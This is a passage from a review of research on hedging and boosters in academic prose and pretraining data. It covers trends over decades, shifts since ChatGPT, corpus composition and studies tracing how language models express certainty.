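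Both teams found that hedging fell in the humanities and social sciences. Their findings for the natural sciences and engineering contradict each other, and the earlier research that Yang and Guo review doesn't settle the disagreement. Poole and colleagues (2019) found fewer hedges and more boosters in biochemistry articles between 1972 and 2017, the reverse of what Hyland and Jiang found in biology. Deng and colleagues (2021) found that hedges generally rose in science and engineering dissertations. Hedging stayed level in the CHI papers on human-computer interaction that Kosch and colleagues studied, with a median of 98 hedges per 10,000 words in 1982, 107 in 2010 and 100 in 2026.

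Small samples probably account for some of the disagreement. Yang and Guo had 20 articles per discipline and year, and Hyland and Jiang had 30. Yang and Guo tested significance with a log-likelihood test on the total counts, which treats each word as a separate observation. But an author who hedges a lot does so throughout the article, so 20 articles contain much less independent information than their word count implies. It is better to resample whole articles, as Kosch and colleagues did to estimate the years when CHI writing changed.

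### The fall in *Science* and in medical abstracts

Automated counts cover larger samples. In *Promoting research by reducing uncertainty in academic writing*, Yao, Wei and Wang (2023) searched the full texts of more than 2,600 research articles published in *Science* from 1997 to 2021 for about 50 hedging terms, such as "could", "appear to" and "approximately". Their frequency fell from 115.8 to 67.42 per 10,000 words, a drop of about 42%, or 2.2% a year. Behind the Black's blog post *Scientists increasingly put politics over uncertainty in their research papers* quotes these figures from the journal's own news report.

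Medical abstracts show a similar trend over a longer period. Bas's *Scientific writing in health and medicine is more direct and attention-grabbing* describes an analysis by Hohmann and colleagues (2025) of nearly 21 million abstracts from 1950 to 2021 in PubMed, a database of medical research. In the 1950s almost one word in 100 was a hedge, and the rate has since nearly halved. Sentences also shrank, from 29 words in 1960 to fewer than 15 in 2021. If hedges were spread evenly, about one sentence in three or four would have contained a hedge at the start of the period, and about one in thirteen at the end. The share of hedged sentences would have fallen much further than the rate per word, so it matters which measure a study reports.

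The causes are uncertain. Yao and colleagues propose that authors drop hedges to promote their research, and they found that the fall in hedging in *Science* correlates with a rise in positive language. Positive language has also become more common in PubMed abstracts, where the frequency of 25 words such as "novel" and "unprecedented" rose from 2.0% in 1974–80 to 17.5% in 2014, according to Scientific American's *Study Reveals Amazing Surge in Scientific Hype*. But the correlation in *Science* is weak evidence that promotion explains the fall in hedging, because any two things that move steadily over 25 years will correlate, even if they are unrelated.

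Hyland and Jiang tentatively suggest that the soft fields now publish more quantitative studies, which leave less room for open interpretation. Hu and Cao (2015), cited by Yang and Guo, provide some support for this. In a comparison within the social sciences, they found that the use of hedges and boosters differed between types of research as well as between disciplines.

A change in the mix of sections could also lower the rate, even if authors became no less cautious. Suppose that authors write 200 hedges per 10,000 words when interpreting results and 50 when describing methods. An article split evenly between the two has a rate of 125. If methods grow to 70% of the text, the rate drops to 95, a fall of 24%. Articles have become much longer, and their sections may not have grown evenly. Researchers have to count hedges in each section separately to rule this out.

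The mix of authors changes too. Thelwall's review includes studies in which native English speakers hedged more than Vietnamese authors in the same field, or used a wider range of hedges than Serbian authors. A journal's hedging rate may therefore change only because it starts to publish more international research.

The most recent figures from each corpus, given below, show why these studies can't be used together to find a typical hedging rate for scientific prose.

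| Research articles | How the researchers counted | Hedges per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Eight disciplines (Hyland's corpus) | hedges within a list of 320 items, checked by hand | 145 |
| Four disciplines, 2015 | hedges within a list of 140 items, checked by hand | 126 to 149 |
| Four disciplines, 2020 | hedges within a list of over 200 items, checked by hand | 71 to 88 |
| *Science*, 2021 | about 50 terms, automated | 67 |
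| CHI conference, 2026 | 57 words, automated | 100 |

These figures don't show that computer scientists hedge more than historians, because the studies used different word lists, checking methods and journals. Only differences within a single study, where the method stayed the same, are much evidence of how the writers differ. Comparing a model's output with human text likewise requires running the same count on both, rather than using a published figure.

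### Abstracts and full texts

Hedging also varies within an article. Mur-Dueñas (2021), whose results Thelwall cites, compared the sections of business management articles in English and Spanish. Hedges were more common in the introductions and discussions than in the methods and conclusions, and more common in the English articles than in the Spanish ones.

Abstracts are usually free to read but many full articles are not, so a language model may be trained on only a paper's abstract and learn a more confident version of its findings than the full text gives. Thelwall tested whether abstracts are more confident than full texts, using about 34,000 articles from eight journals published by MDPI, ranging from *Humanities* to the mathematics journal *Fractal and Fractional*.

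Thelwall measured claim strength with GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, instead of counting hedges. The model was given each full article and scored how strongly the authors claimed their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion, from 1 (very weak) to 10 (very strong). About 14,100 articles got all three scores, only 193 of them from *Humanities*. Many of the others had no separate discussion or conclusion.

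In six of the eight journals, the claim was weaker in the discussion than in the abstract or the conclusion. Most of these differences were statistically significant. In *Humanities* and the social science journal, the three sections scored about the same.

When asked separately about whole articles, the model rated claims as weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in the most mathematical fields. It found hedges in nearly every article in most journals, but less often in *Electronics* and *Fractal and Fractional*, where boosters were more common. The order of the fields broadly matches Hyland's counts, which is reassuring because the methods have almost nothing in common.

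Thelwall did not compare the scores with human judgements, because the aim was to find out how a language model would interpret the text. This limits what the scores can show about how authors actually write. Thelwall acknowledges that the model might rate a mathematics article highly because mathematics has a reputation for certainty. This is less of a problem when comparing an article's abstract with its discussion, because the subject is the same in both. But the model may also expect discussions to be cautious, and score them accordingly.

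Counts of hedges show the same pattern, but the difference is small. In the hand-labelled BioScope corpus, the share of sentences with a hedge was less than two percentage points higher in full papers than in abstracts. The corpus has only nine full papers, and their methods sections probably lowered the share. A better test would compare each abstract with the discussion section of the same article.

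Trends can differ between sections too. In applied linguistics, Gillaerts and Van de Velde (2010) found that hedges in abstracts had increased in recent years, but Xie and colleagues (2024) found an overall decline in discussion sections over the past three decades. Yang and Guo, who review both, point out that an abstract has to advertise the article as well as summarise it. A trend in abstracts is therefore poor evidence about full texts, which matters because most counts since ChatGPT's release cover only abstracts.

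### News, encyclopedias, forums and speech

Comparisons with speech suggest that academic prose is not the most hedged kind of English, despite scientists' reputation for hedging everything. *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (2012) quotes the view that an unhedged claim in a research article "is probably not a statement of new knowledge".

Hyland and Jiang note that people mark their stance far less openly in academic prose than in other registers. Biber (2006) found that even academic speech contained more such markers than academic writing. The cartoon retellings that Paige and colleagues used contained about 400 hedge words per 10,000, compared with 145 hedges in Hyland's articles. This comparison exaggerates the gap, since a phrase like "or something" counts as two words in the first figure but would count as only one hedge in the second. Also, many of the spoken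 hedges were approximators such as "kind of".

Frequent hedging may make a chatbot sound academic, but it doesn't show that the chatbot has learned from academic text. The choice of hedges is better evidence, because some, such as "these results suggest", are rare in conversation, while others, such as "or something", are rare in journals.

A large study by researchers at the University of Michigan School of Information found that journalists tended to temper scientific claims rather than exaggerate them, contrary to the popular belief that they strip out scientists' caution (UMSI, 2022). This result concerns the certainty of claims as a whole, so it can't be converted into a number of hedges per 10,000 words.

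Hedging rates in encyclopedias and forums are harder to compare with those in other genres. The labels on the Wikipedia sentences from the CoNLL-2010 competition mark weasel words rather than hedged findings, so the share of sentences with these labels can't be compared with the share of hedged sentences in biology articles. Forum answers don't have even these labels, so a researcher who needs a baseline for them will have to build one.

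### Changes since ChatGPT

ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, and many scientists now draft or polish papers with language models. Three recent studies compared hedge counts from before and after that date, and each got a different result.

Hedging has fallen most clearly in machine learning. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) covers 44,946 papers from four leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2020 and 2025. It counts ten hedging words in the abstracts: "may", "might", "could", "possibly", "potentially", "suggest", "indicate", "appear", "seem" and "likely". Their rate fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 per 1,000 words before ChatGPT to 1.45 after it. The average abstract had 177 words in both periods, so hedges fell from about one in every three abstracts to about one in every four.

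Assertive words, such as "demonstrate", "outperform" and "prove", barely changed, at 9.29 and 9.25 per 1,000 words. Hedging fell by 31.1% at NeurIPS and 20.7% at ICLR, the two conferences with papers from both before and after ChatGPT, so a change in the mix of conferences can't explain all of the overall fall in hedges. It could explain some of it, because the collection has no ICML or EMNLP papers from before ChatGPT.

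Hedging did not fall at CHI as it did in machine-learning abstracts. Kosch and colleagues compared the three conferences from 2021 to 2023 with the three from 2024 to 2026, the first whose authors could have made wide use of AI tools. The median hedging rate rose from 95.9 to 97.8 per 10,000 words, a difference far from statistically significant. Boosters rose from 42.5 to 49.4, the largest shift between neighbouring three-year periods in the conference's history. CHI papers therefore became somewhat more assertive, which machine-learning abstracts did not.

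Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, used a method that takes earlier trends into account. They analysed 638,937 abstracts from arXiv and medRxiv, two servers where scientists post papers before peer review, up to April 2026. For each group of papers they calculated the average hedging rate in each month and fitted an interrupted time series:

rate = β₀ + β₁ × *t* + β₂ × *I* + β₃ × *T*

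In this model, *t* is the number of the month, *I* is 0 before November 2022 and 1 from then on, and *T* is the number of months since that point. β₁ is the trend before ChatGPT, β₂ is any sudden jump in November 2022, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. To compare groups, the researchers converted β₃ to a yearly figure and divided it by the standard deviation of the monthly values before ChatGPT.

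| Abstracts | Number | Change in slope, hedges | Change in slope, certainty terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, artificial intelligence | 403,247 | −1.31 | +1.10 (not significant) |
| arXiv, statistics | 115,255 | −0.98 | +0.70 |
| arXiv, quantitative biology | 38,424 | −0.56 | +0.65 (not significant) |
| medRxiv, medicine | 82,011 | +0.81 | +1.39 |

All four changes for hedges are significant, but they are changes of slope, so a negative one doesn't have to mean fewer hedges. In quantitative biology, a change of −0.56 would leave hedging practically flat if it had been rising by 0.5 units a year, and would make it fall faster if it had already been falling. Hubarava and Ineichen summarise the changes by saying that hedging declined in the three arXiv groups and increased in medRxiv, but a reader needs β₁ as well, or a plot of the monthly rates, to check this.

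The medical result is striking because hedges and certainty terms both became more common, but it rests on the shortest baseline. The medRxiv data begin in June 2019, so most of the period before ChatGPT falls in the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical preprints were atypical. A return to ordinary subjects after 2022 might have changed the slope even without AI.

### How much AI writing can explain

Jang and colleagues regard the fall in hedging in machine-learning abstracts as consistent with AI assistance that removes cautious wording. They argue that assertive words should have risen as hedges fell if research norms had become bolder, but assertive words did not rise.

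The older counts weaken this argument considerably. Between 1960 and 1990, hedging in Yang and Guo's corpus fell by a third in both mechanical engineering and physics, while boosters fell by only 4% and 8%. That is much the same pattern, and it arose decades before anyone could write a paper with a language model, so human authors evidently can drop hedges without adding boosters.

The long decline of hedging in *Science* and in medical abstracts also complicates before-and-after comparisons. If hedging was already falling, papers written after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 will contain fewer hedges than earlier ones even if ChatGPT had no effect. Jang and colleagues include no papers from before 2020, so they have little data for measuring an earlier trend.

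The speed of the decline gives some support to the AI explanation. The average paper in the later SciZoom group appeared about two and a half years after the average paper in the earlier one. Hedging fell by 22.8% between the groups, compared with the fall of about 6% expected over that time at the pace of the decline in *Science*. Hedging may have been declining faster in machine learning anyway, but the slope for AI papers on arXiv, where the data go back to 2015, also shifted downwards relative to its earlier course.

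Next comes the question of whether enough authors used AI to produce such a drop. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate by Liang and colleagues that language models had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If all other abstracts kept their hedges, then:

overall fall = share of abstracts modified × fall within the modified abstracts

Even if the 22.5% of abstracts estimated to be AI-modified had lost every hedge, that would not quite explain the overall fall of 22.8%. Allowing for a background decline of 6%, they would still have to lose about four fifths of their hedges, which seems too much for a tool that people often use to polish grammar. The true share of modified abstracts may well be higher, since machine-learning researchers were probably early users and the papers run to 2025. If half of the abstracts had been through a model, a loss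 of about 36% in each would be enough, given the same background decline. But a quarter of the later papers are from 2023, when many authors had barely started to use these tools. AI editing could explain some of the fall, but it could explain all of it only if use was much wider than estimated.

CHI authors clearly did pick up some of the vocabulary of AI writing, but their rate of hedging didn't change. The rate of "delve", a word earlier chatbots used often, rose about ninefold between 2022 and 2024. It rose almost as much in papers that never mention language models, so quotations from chatbots don't explain the increase. By 2026 it was back to its 2022 level. Other changes in CHI prose, such as the shift to longer words, began around 2021 or 2022, before authors could have used the tools, so recent changes shouldn't all be attributed to ChatGPT.

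The results from CHI and from machine learning may still be compatible. Kosch and colleagues counted hedges in full texts, while the other two teams counted them in abstracts, which authors may be more inclined to write or edit with a chatbot. Most words on the CHI list, such as "often", "relatively" and "typically", are also missing from the SciZoom list, and a rise in these could hide a fall in "may" and "might". Kosch and colleagues could check this by counting the ten SciZoom words separately in CHI abstracts and full texts.

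Hubarava and Ineichen tested their method with placebo dates, and other studies should do the same. They refitted the model as if the break had come in January of 2018, 2019, 2020 or 2021 instead of November 2022. The earlier dates often produced changes in the same direction, which shows that some drift was already under way, but November 2022 gave the largest change in 19 of 20 comparisons. The five features in the published check include "moreover" and the em dash but not hedges. The researchers decline to attribute the changes to AI, and list machine translation, editorial practice and fashion as other possible causes.

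None of these counts directly measures how a model edits a text. Experiments that give a model a hedged passage to revise test much more directly whether AI assistance removes caution. A study of training text should record the date of every document, because papers from before November 2022 are almost free of chatbot prose and provide a human baseline. Later papers may contain hedging that a model has already altered, and a new model trained on them would partly be learning from earlier models.

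## Measuring certainty words in pretraining text

Research articles are a small part of the text that language models learn from. Much of the rest comes from blogs, online shops, news sites and forums, where people hedge for different reasons and with different words. Some developers publish their training text, so researchers can count its hedges and boosters directly.

### What the collections contain

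*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes an 825 GiB collection of English text from 22 sources, ranging from medical papers to film subtitles. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes Dolma 3 Mix, a far larger collection of 5.9 trillion tokens that the Allen Institute for AI used to train open models. Dolma 3 Mix does not list forums or books separately, so the table below adds a mix that does, with about 60 billion tokens, from *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026).

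| Share of the collection | The Pile | Dolma 3 Mix | 2026 research mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic papers and abstracts | 27.1% | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| General web pages | 28.1% | 76.1% | 40.2% |
| Books | 15.0% | not listed | 8.1% |
| Forums | 5.8% | not listed | 11.9% |

(The Pile's shares are of bytes and the others of tokens. Its forums are Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and Hacker News.)

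Dolma 3 Mix surely contains forum posts, but they are mixed in with its other web pages. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text into 24 formats. Personal blogs made up 22.9% of the text, product pages 11.5%, comment sections and discussion forums 8.3%, academic writing 2.7%, and question-and-answer forums 0.8%. If the web pages in Dolma 3 Mix had the same proportions, forums and comments would be about 7% of the whole collection.

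Developers filter web pages for quality, and each filter favours some formats. One filter that Wettig and colleagues tested selects text resembling a reference set made up mostly of chatbot conversations, and it raised the share of question-and-answer forums from 0.8% to 2.6%. Another selects for educational value, and it raised the share of academic writing from 2.7% to 9.7% while nearly halving that of comment sections. A developer who picks a filter to improve benchmark scores therefore also changes the mix of hedging conventions in the training text.

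The mix of genres in a collection most affects the frequency of phrases that belong to one genre. Suppose that "these results suggest" occurs 100 times per million words in academic text and once per million elsewhere. It would occur about 28 times per million words in a collection with the Pile's share of academic text, and 4 or 5 times per million with the 2026 research mix's share. A model trained on the second collection may still learn what belongs in a paper, but the mix should affect its wording more when the prompt gives few clues about genre, as a bare question does.

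Developers also repeat some sources. One pass through the Pile includes two passes over PubMed Central and Stack Exchange and three over Wikipedia. The Olmo team repeated its 21.4 billion tokens of arXiv papers to reach 50.8 billion, but dropped almost half of its web text. Researchers should therefore count phrases in the final mix, or multiply the count in each source by the number of passes.

### Searching for a phrase

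Scanning trillions of tokens for every phrase would take too long, so researchers build an index first. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index of 1.4 trillion tokens that takes about two days to build on a single large machine and fills 10 terabytes of disk. Researchers can then use it to count a phrase of any length, and find every place it occurs, in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

An index of this kind matches exact sequences of tokens, so the researcher has to list every variant of a phrase. "I'm sure", "I am sure" and "i'm sure" each need a separate search, as does "I’m sure" with a curly apostrophe. The entry "seem-" on van Nuenen and Sachdeva's short hedge list becomes "seem", "seems", "seemed", "seeming" and "seemingly". Their negation filter is harder to reproduce because a count doesn't include the words before each match. Researchers usually handle this by retrieving a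 random sample of matches and reading them.

A longer phrase can reverse the meaning of a shorter one inside it. "As far as I know" is a hedge, but it contains "I know", which many people would list as a booster. Subtracting the count of the long phrase from the count of the short one fixes this.

The choice of denominator also affects the rate. Indexes count tokens, and the number of tokens per word varies by source because formulas and program code break into many small pieces. A rate per million tokens can therefore make arXiv papers look less hedged than they are. Converting token counts to word counts separately for each source avoids the problem.

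Copyright disputes have led to takedowns of the Pile, so anyone starting now might prefer an openly licensed collection. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including papers, Stack Exchange, parliamentary debates and video transcripts. The licences skew the collection in ways that matter for hedging, since many of its books date from before 1929 and it has the abstract of every arXiv paper but the full text of only some.

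### Fifty phrases and 653 questions

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues used the Pile to explain an odd result with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They had added a phrase after each trivia question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's", and let the model finish the sentence.

The phrases came from the linguistics literature, the researchers' own ideas and suggestions by crowd workers. Of the 50 templates, 31 weakened the claim ("Perhaps it's", "Wikipedia says it's"), 18 strengthened it ("Undoubtedly it's", "We realize it's") and one was a plain "It's". The questions came from four sets:

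| Question set | Contents | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | trivia | 200 |
| Natural Questions | questions typed into Google | 200 |
| Jeopardy | clues from the quiz show | 200 |
| CountryQA | capitals of countries | 53 |

An answer counted as right if the correct name, or an accepted variant, appeared within the next ten tokens. The researchers also read 1,000 answers to check that this rule didn't accept sentences such as "The answer is not Paris."

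GPT-3 answered 47% of questions correctly after phrases that weaken certainty and 40% after phrases that strengthen it. The gap was 17 percentage points on questions about capitals, where accuracy was only 14% after "We realize it's" but 100% after many other phrases. Factive verbs such as "realize" caused most of the drop in accuracy.

Most phrases lowered GPT-3's accuracy, though the weakening ones lowered it less than the strengthening ones. On TriviaQA, the plain question with no added phrase scored 62.5%, and only "Online says it's" scored higher, at 66%. On Jeopardy, the plain question scored highest, followed by "It must be", a strengthener. Natural Questions was the exception, with seven phrases scoring higher than the plain question.

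Zhou and colleagues also tested five other OpenAI models. The last column below, calculated from their accuracy figures, compares the number of wrong answers after boosters with the number after hedges.

| Model | Accuracy after boosters | Accuracy after hedges | Gap in points | Wrong answers after boosters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada (smallest) | 9.1% | 7.9% | −1.2 | 1% fewer |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 25.7% | 27.2% | 1.5 | 2% more |
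| GPT-3 Curie | 31.3% | 33.3% | 2.0 | 3% more |
| GPT-3 Davinci (largest) | 39.2% | 46.8% | 7.6 | 14% more |
| text-davinci-003 | 58.9% | 64.2% | 5.3 | 15% more |
| GPT-4 | 79.3% | 82.2% | 2.9 | 16% more |

The gap in GPT-4 was less than half of that in the largest GPT-3. But GPT-4 made far fewer mistakes overall, and boosters increased its mistakes by about the same proportion as they did for the largest GPT-3. Whether GPT-4 was less sensitive to confident wording therefore depends on whether sensitivity is measured by the absolute gap or the proportional increase in mistakes. The comparison is also a little uneven, because the researchers ran GPT-4 with randomness turned off and the other models with it on.

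No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, so the size of the effect today is unknown. A repeat would need harder questions, since a current model should get nearly every capital right regardless of the phrase. The researcher would also need to write the first words of the model's answer, which is easiest with open weights.

### Looking for the cause in Stack Exchange

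Rare wording didn't explain the result, since accuracy had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how improbable each phrase was under the model. Hedges also didn't raise the probability assigned to the right answer. When the model answered TriviaQA questions correctly, it assigned the right answer an average probability of 53% after weakening phrases and 55% after strengthening ones. After weakening phrases, it spread the remaining probability more evenly over the alternatives.

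Zhou and colleagues then searched the Pile and noticed that confident phrases often appeared in questions. To check this, they counted twelve phrases in its Stack Exchange section, where questions and answers are easy to tell apart. The rates are per million words:

| Phrase | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I know" | 245.2 | 69.0 |
| "I'm sure" or "I am sure" | 25.1 | 19.5 |
| "It must be" | 7.8 | 14.3 |
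| **All seven certainty phrases** | **279.6** | **103.7** |
| "I think" | 162.2 | 302.7 |
| "It should be" | 34.3 | 68.2 |
| "It could be" | 12.3 | 28.3 |
| "It might be" | 10.3 | 33.6 |
| "Maybe it's" | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| **All five uncertainty phrases** | **222.3** | **436.2** |

If the site had equal amounts of question and answer text, the chance that a given phrase came from an answer would be:

chance = rate in answers ÷ (rate in answers + rate in questions)

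This is 104 ÷ (104 + 280), or 27%, for certainty phrases and 436 ÷ (436 + 222), or 66%, for uncertainty phrases. The rates imply about a third more question text than answer text, which lowers the chances to 22% and 59%.

Here is how a model could pick up a bad habit from this. Suppose that 60% of these phrases in answers lead straight to a solution, but only 5% of those in questions do, whether the phrase is confident or not. A model that paid no attention to whether it was in a question or an answer would minimise its training penalty by predicting a solution with these probabilities:

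- after a certainty phrase, 0.27 × 60% + 0.73 × 5% = 20%
- after an uncertainty phrase, 0.66 × 60% + 0.34 × 5% = 41%

Confident answers in this example are as good as hesitant ones, but the model would learn to predict a solution half as often after confident wording, solely because of where people use the phrases.

However, the prompts in the experiment put each phrase after "A:", a common label for an answer. A model that made full use of this label would ignore what people write in questions, and the difference in the example would disappear. The explanation therefore requires a model that uses the label imperfectly, which is plausible for GPT-3 but less so for GPT-4.

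A bigger problem is that "I know" accounts for the entire gap in certainty phrases between questions and answers. Without it, the other six occur about 34 times per million words in questions and 35 times in answers, so the chance that one comes from an answer is 50%. People asking for help have good reason to write "I know", as in "I know how to open the file, but not how to save it", so the phrase is a poor measure of confidence in general. The finding for uncertainty phrases is more robust, because without "I think", the other four are still more than twice as common in answers as in questions.

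### What people mean by "I'm sure"

Zhou and colleagues also read 100 samples of "I'm sure" and "I think". In questions, people used "I'm sure" 34 times to admit ignorance or to mark themselves as part of the group, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error", and another 22 times to narrow down the problem by ruling something out. In answers, people used "I think" 25 times to give a polite instruction or correction, such as "I think you meant to write", when they may have had no doubt. This matches what Hyland found in research articles, where hedges also serve social purposes.

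In a further experiment, the researchers added percentages to the prompts, from "I'm 0% sure it's" to "I'm 100% sure it's". Accuracy usually peaked between 70% and 90% and dropped at 100%. The stated percentage was also a poor guide to accuracy, since GPT-3 was right only 57% of the time on TriviaQA after "I'm 90% sure it's".

To explain the drop at 100%, they examined 50 uses of "100%" from questions and 50 from answers, excluding program code. Of these, 44 were negated, and half of those expressed uncertainty, as in "I'm not 100% sure". Only three of the 100 stated complete certainty. A model trained on such text could plausibly associate "100% sure" with doubt. But the sample is small, and many of the negated uses concerned reliability or accuracy rather than anyone's confidence.

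### How far the explanation goes

The link between the counts and the accuracy gap is only a loose correlation, because the counted phrases differ from the tested ones. Factive verbs such as "realize" and "understand" accounted for most of the accuracy loss in the experiment, but the researchers didn't count them. "I know", which dominates the counts, was not a tested template, although "We know it's" was. A better test would count all 50 templates and check whether those more common in answers also led to higher accuracy. "It must be" fits that pattern, since it was more common in answers and led to the highest accuracy of all the phrases on Jeopardy, but one phrase is not enough to establish it.

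All the counts also come from Stack Exchange, a network of sites, much of it about programming, that makes up about 5% of the Pile. People may use "I'm sure" quite differently in medical papers or novels. OpenAI's models did not necessarily train on the Pile. Gao and colleagues state that GPT-3 didn't, although its training text may well have included some of the same pages.

The main experiment varied the wording of the prompt, so it doesn't show when a model will hedge by itself. To test this, Zhou and colleagues ran a small side experiment in which they gave GPT-3 about 50 examples, with a hedge wherever the model had put less than 50% probability on the right answer. On 100 new TriviaQA questions, GPT-3 was right 74% of the time when it hedged and 83% when it didn't, so it had learned a little about when to hedge. When the examples taught it to use boosters instead, it was right about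 80% of the time with or without one, so it had learned nothing useful about when to sound certain.

Pretraining text may also matter less for today's chatbots than for GPT-3. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) reports that base models produced far fewer epistemic markers than instruction-tuned ones on the same questions. The prompts asked for these markers, so the base models may have been worse at following instructions. Even so, counting markers in pretraining text alone would poorly predict how often the tuned models hedge.

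*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) shows how a phrase can come almost entirely from post-training. Šekrst counted statements in which an AI denies being conscious, both in pretraining text and in the example dialogues used in post-training. The denials were almost absent from pretraining text but common in the dialogues, even though one model's dialogues had only about 0.6 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion in pretraining. Researchers who study hedging should search both kinds of text for the same phrases. If "It's important to note that this may vary" is rare in pretraining text but common in the dialogues, scientific convention is unlikely to be its source.

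### Counting hedges by scientific field

Nobody seems to have published a count of hedges by scientific field in a pretraining dataset. A rough count would be possible with the Pile, which stores text from some fields separately. Judging by its file sizes, it contains about 3.1 million biomedical papers from PubMed Central, 1.3 million papers from arXiv (mostly mathematics, computer science and physics) and 34,000 from PhilPapers, a philosophy database. By comparison, Hyland's corpus had 30 philosophy articles.

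A finer count would take these steps:

1. Label each paper by field. ArXiv categories and journal names cover many papers, and a classifier can label the rest. Dolma 3 sorts its academic documents into 24 topics, but these are too broad, since one topic covers science and technology together. Wettig and colleagues suggest that their method could sort papers into detailed subjects. It has a large model label a sample and trains a small model to imitate the labels.
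2. Keep only papers from before ChatGPT's release. The academic documents in Dolma 3 run to December 2024.
3. Remove references, formulas and tables, and separate abstracts, methods and discussions where possible.
4. Apply one word list to every field, and check it against a hand-labelled sample from each.
5. Calculate a rate for each paper, and resample whole papers to estimate the uncertainty.
6. Weight each paper by how often it appears in the final training mix, because filters and repeated passes could change the balance within a field.

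Even a perfect count of papers would miss much of what a model learns about a field. Most text about medicine, for example, may come from health blogs and news stories rather than journals. Wettig and colleagues label web pages separately by topic and format, so a researcher could compare hedging in academic writing about health with hedging in health blogs.

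## Testing whether training causes the way a model hedges

Counts of hedges in a training collection show what a model could have learned from it. To find out whether the text actually shaped the model's hedging, researchers can use three kinds of test, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Test | What researchers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing | Look for the training examples that most affected a particular output | The link is only an estimate unless they retrain the model without those examples |
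| Comparing stages | Give the same prompts to a model before and after post-training | Post-training changes many things at once |
| Altering the text | Train matched models on texts that differ only in their hedges | Training is expensive, so the models are usually small |

Post-training is the main rival explanation. A chatbot may hedge as it does because of how people or programs graded its answers. If so, the scientific hedging in its pretraining text would matter much less.

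### Tracing stated confidence to training examples

In January 2026, Xia and colleagues introduced TracVC, a method for tracing the probability that a model states for its own answer. They wanted to know whether examples about the subject of the question affect this number more than examples that merely mention confidence. For a question about who escaped from Alcatraz, the first kind might be a page about the prison, and the second a page that contains "confidence" and "0.9". The method has four steps:

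1. Ask the question and tell the model to give only the answer. Then ask for the probability, between 0.0 and 1.0, that the answer is correct.
2. Search the training text for the ten examples that best match the words of the question and answer (content-related), and the ten that best match the words of the confidence prompt and the stated probability (confidence-related). Search pretraining and post-training text separately.
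3. Estimate how strongly each example influenced the model.
4. Compare every content-related example with every confidence-related one, which makes 100 comparisons per question, and count which kind has the higher influence.

The third step uses gradients. The gradient of a text gives the direction in which training on that text would change the model. The influence score compares two of these directions:

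influence = (*g*₁ · *g*₂) ÷ (‖*g*₁‖ × ‖*g*₂‖)

Here *g*₁ is the gradient of the training example, and *g*₂ is the gradient of the whole exchange (the question, the answer, the confidence prompt and the stated probability). The score is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if training on either text would change the model in the same direction, 0 if the directions are unrelated, and negative if they conflict. To reduce computation, Xia and colleagues use only the gradients of the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token as it enters the model.

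The counts from the fourth step, added up over all questions, give the final measure:

content-over-confidence ratio = comparisons with higher influence for content ÷ comparisons with higher influence for confidence

A ratio of 0.78 means that content wins 44% of comparisons, not 78%, because the share is the ratio divided by one plus the ratio. A ratio of 1.42 means 59%. The table gives these shares for three open models from the Allen Institute for AI, tested on 4,817 questions.

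| Model | Pretraining text | Post-training text | Both | Ratio for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 43% | 44% | 44% | 0.78 |
| OLMo2-7B | 53% | 63% | 59% | 1.42 |
| OLMo-7B | 53% | 55% | 54% | 1.16 |

Confidence-related examples won 56% of the comparisons for OLMo2-13B, a modest lead. This is not obviously a fault, since a model has to learn from somewhere how people write probabilities. Xia and colleagues suggest that larger models may pick up superficial patterns more easily, but they tested only one 13B model.

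The result also depends on how one summarises the scores. For OLMo2-13B, the most influential example was usually a confidence-related one from pretraining, which agrees with the ratio, but the ten content-related examples had a higher average influence than the ten confidence-related ones. For OLMo-7B, the top example was also usually confidence-related, but content-related examples had more influence in most comparisons, so the top example and the ratio support opposite conclusions.

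Xia and colleagues recalculated the ratios after deleting the stated probability from the exchange, and the ratios barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.75 and from 1.42 to 1.41. They conclude that the method is robust to variation in the stated confidence. But the result is worrying, because a method for explaining the stated probability should probably give a different result when that probability is removed. The scores may mostly reflect the question, the answer and the request for a probability.

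The search in the second step matches words, so it can miss a relevant page that uses different vocabulary and pick up an irrelevant one that contains "confidence". Twenty examples are also a tiny sample of the training text, and one example can contain both kinds of information. Nobody removed the influential examples and retrained a model to see whether its stated confidence changed.

Above all, TracVC traces numbers that a model gives on request, and a model may learn these from different text than it learns "may" and "suggests". To adapt the method to hedge words, a researcher would need to calculate the second gradient from the hedge alone, so that the rest of the answer doesn't dominate the result. The researcher would also need to compare different examples, for instance ten journal passages and ten forum posts on the same subject, all containing that hedge. If the journal passages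 scored higher in most comparisons, this would be some evidence that the model learned the hedge from scientific writing.

### Models before and after post-training

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the stage at which models become overconfident. Zhou also led the 2023 study of GPT-3 and certainty phrases. They first gave nine models available in 2023, from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families, 284 multiple-choice questions with 49 different prompts, for a total of 125,244 queries.

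At most 5% of answers contained an epistemic marker when the model was not invited to give an explanation or state its certainty, compared with about 65% when it was asked for a level of certainty. Across all prompts except the plainest one, 20% of answers contained a strengthener, such as "I'm certain", and 14% contained a weakener, such as "I'm not sure".

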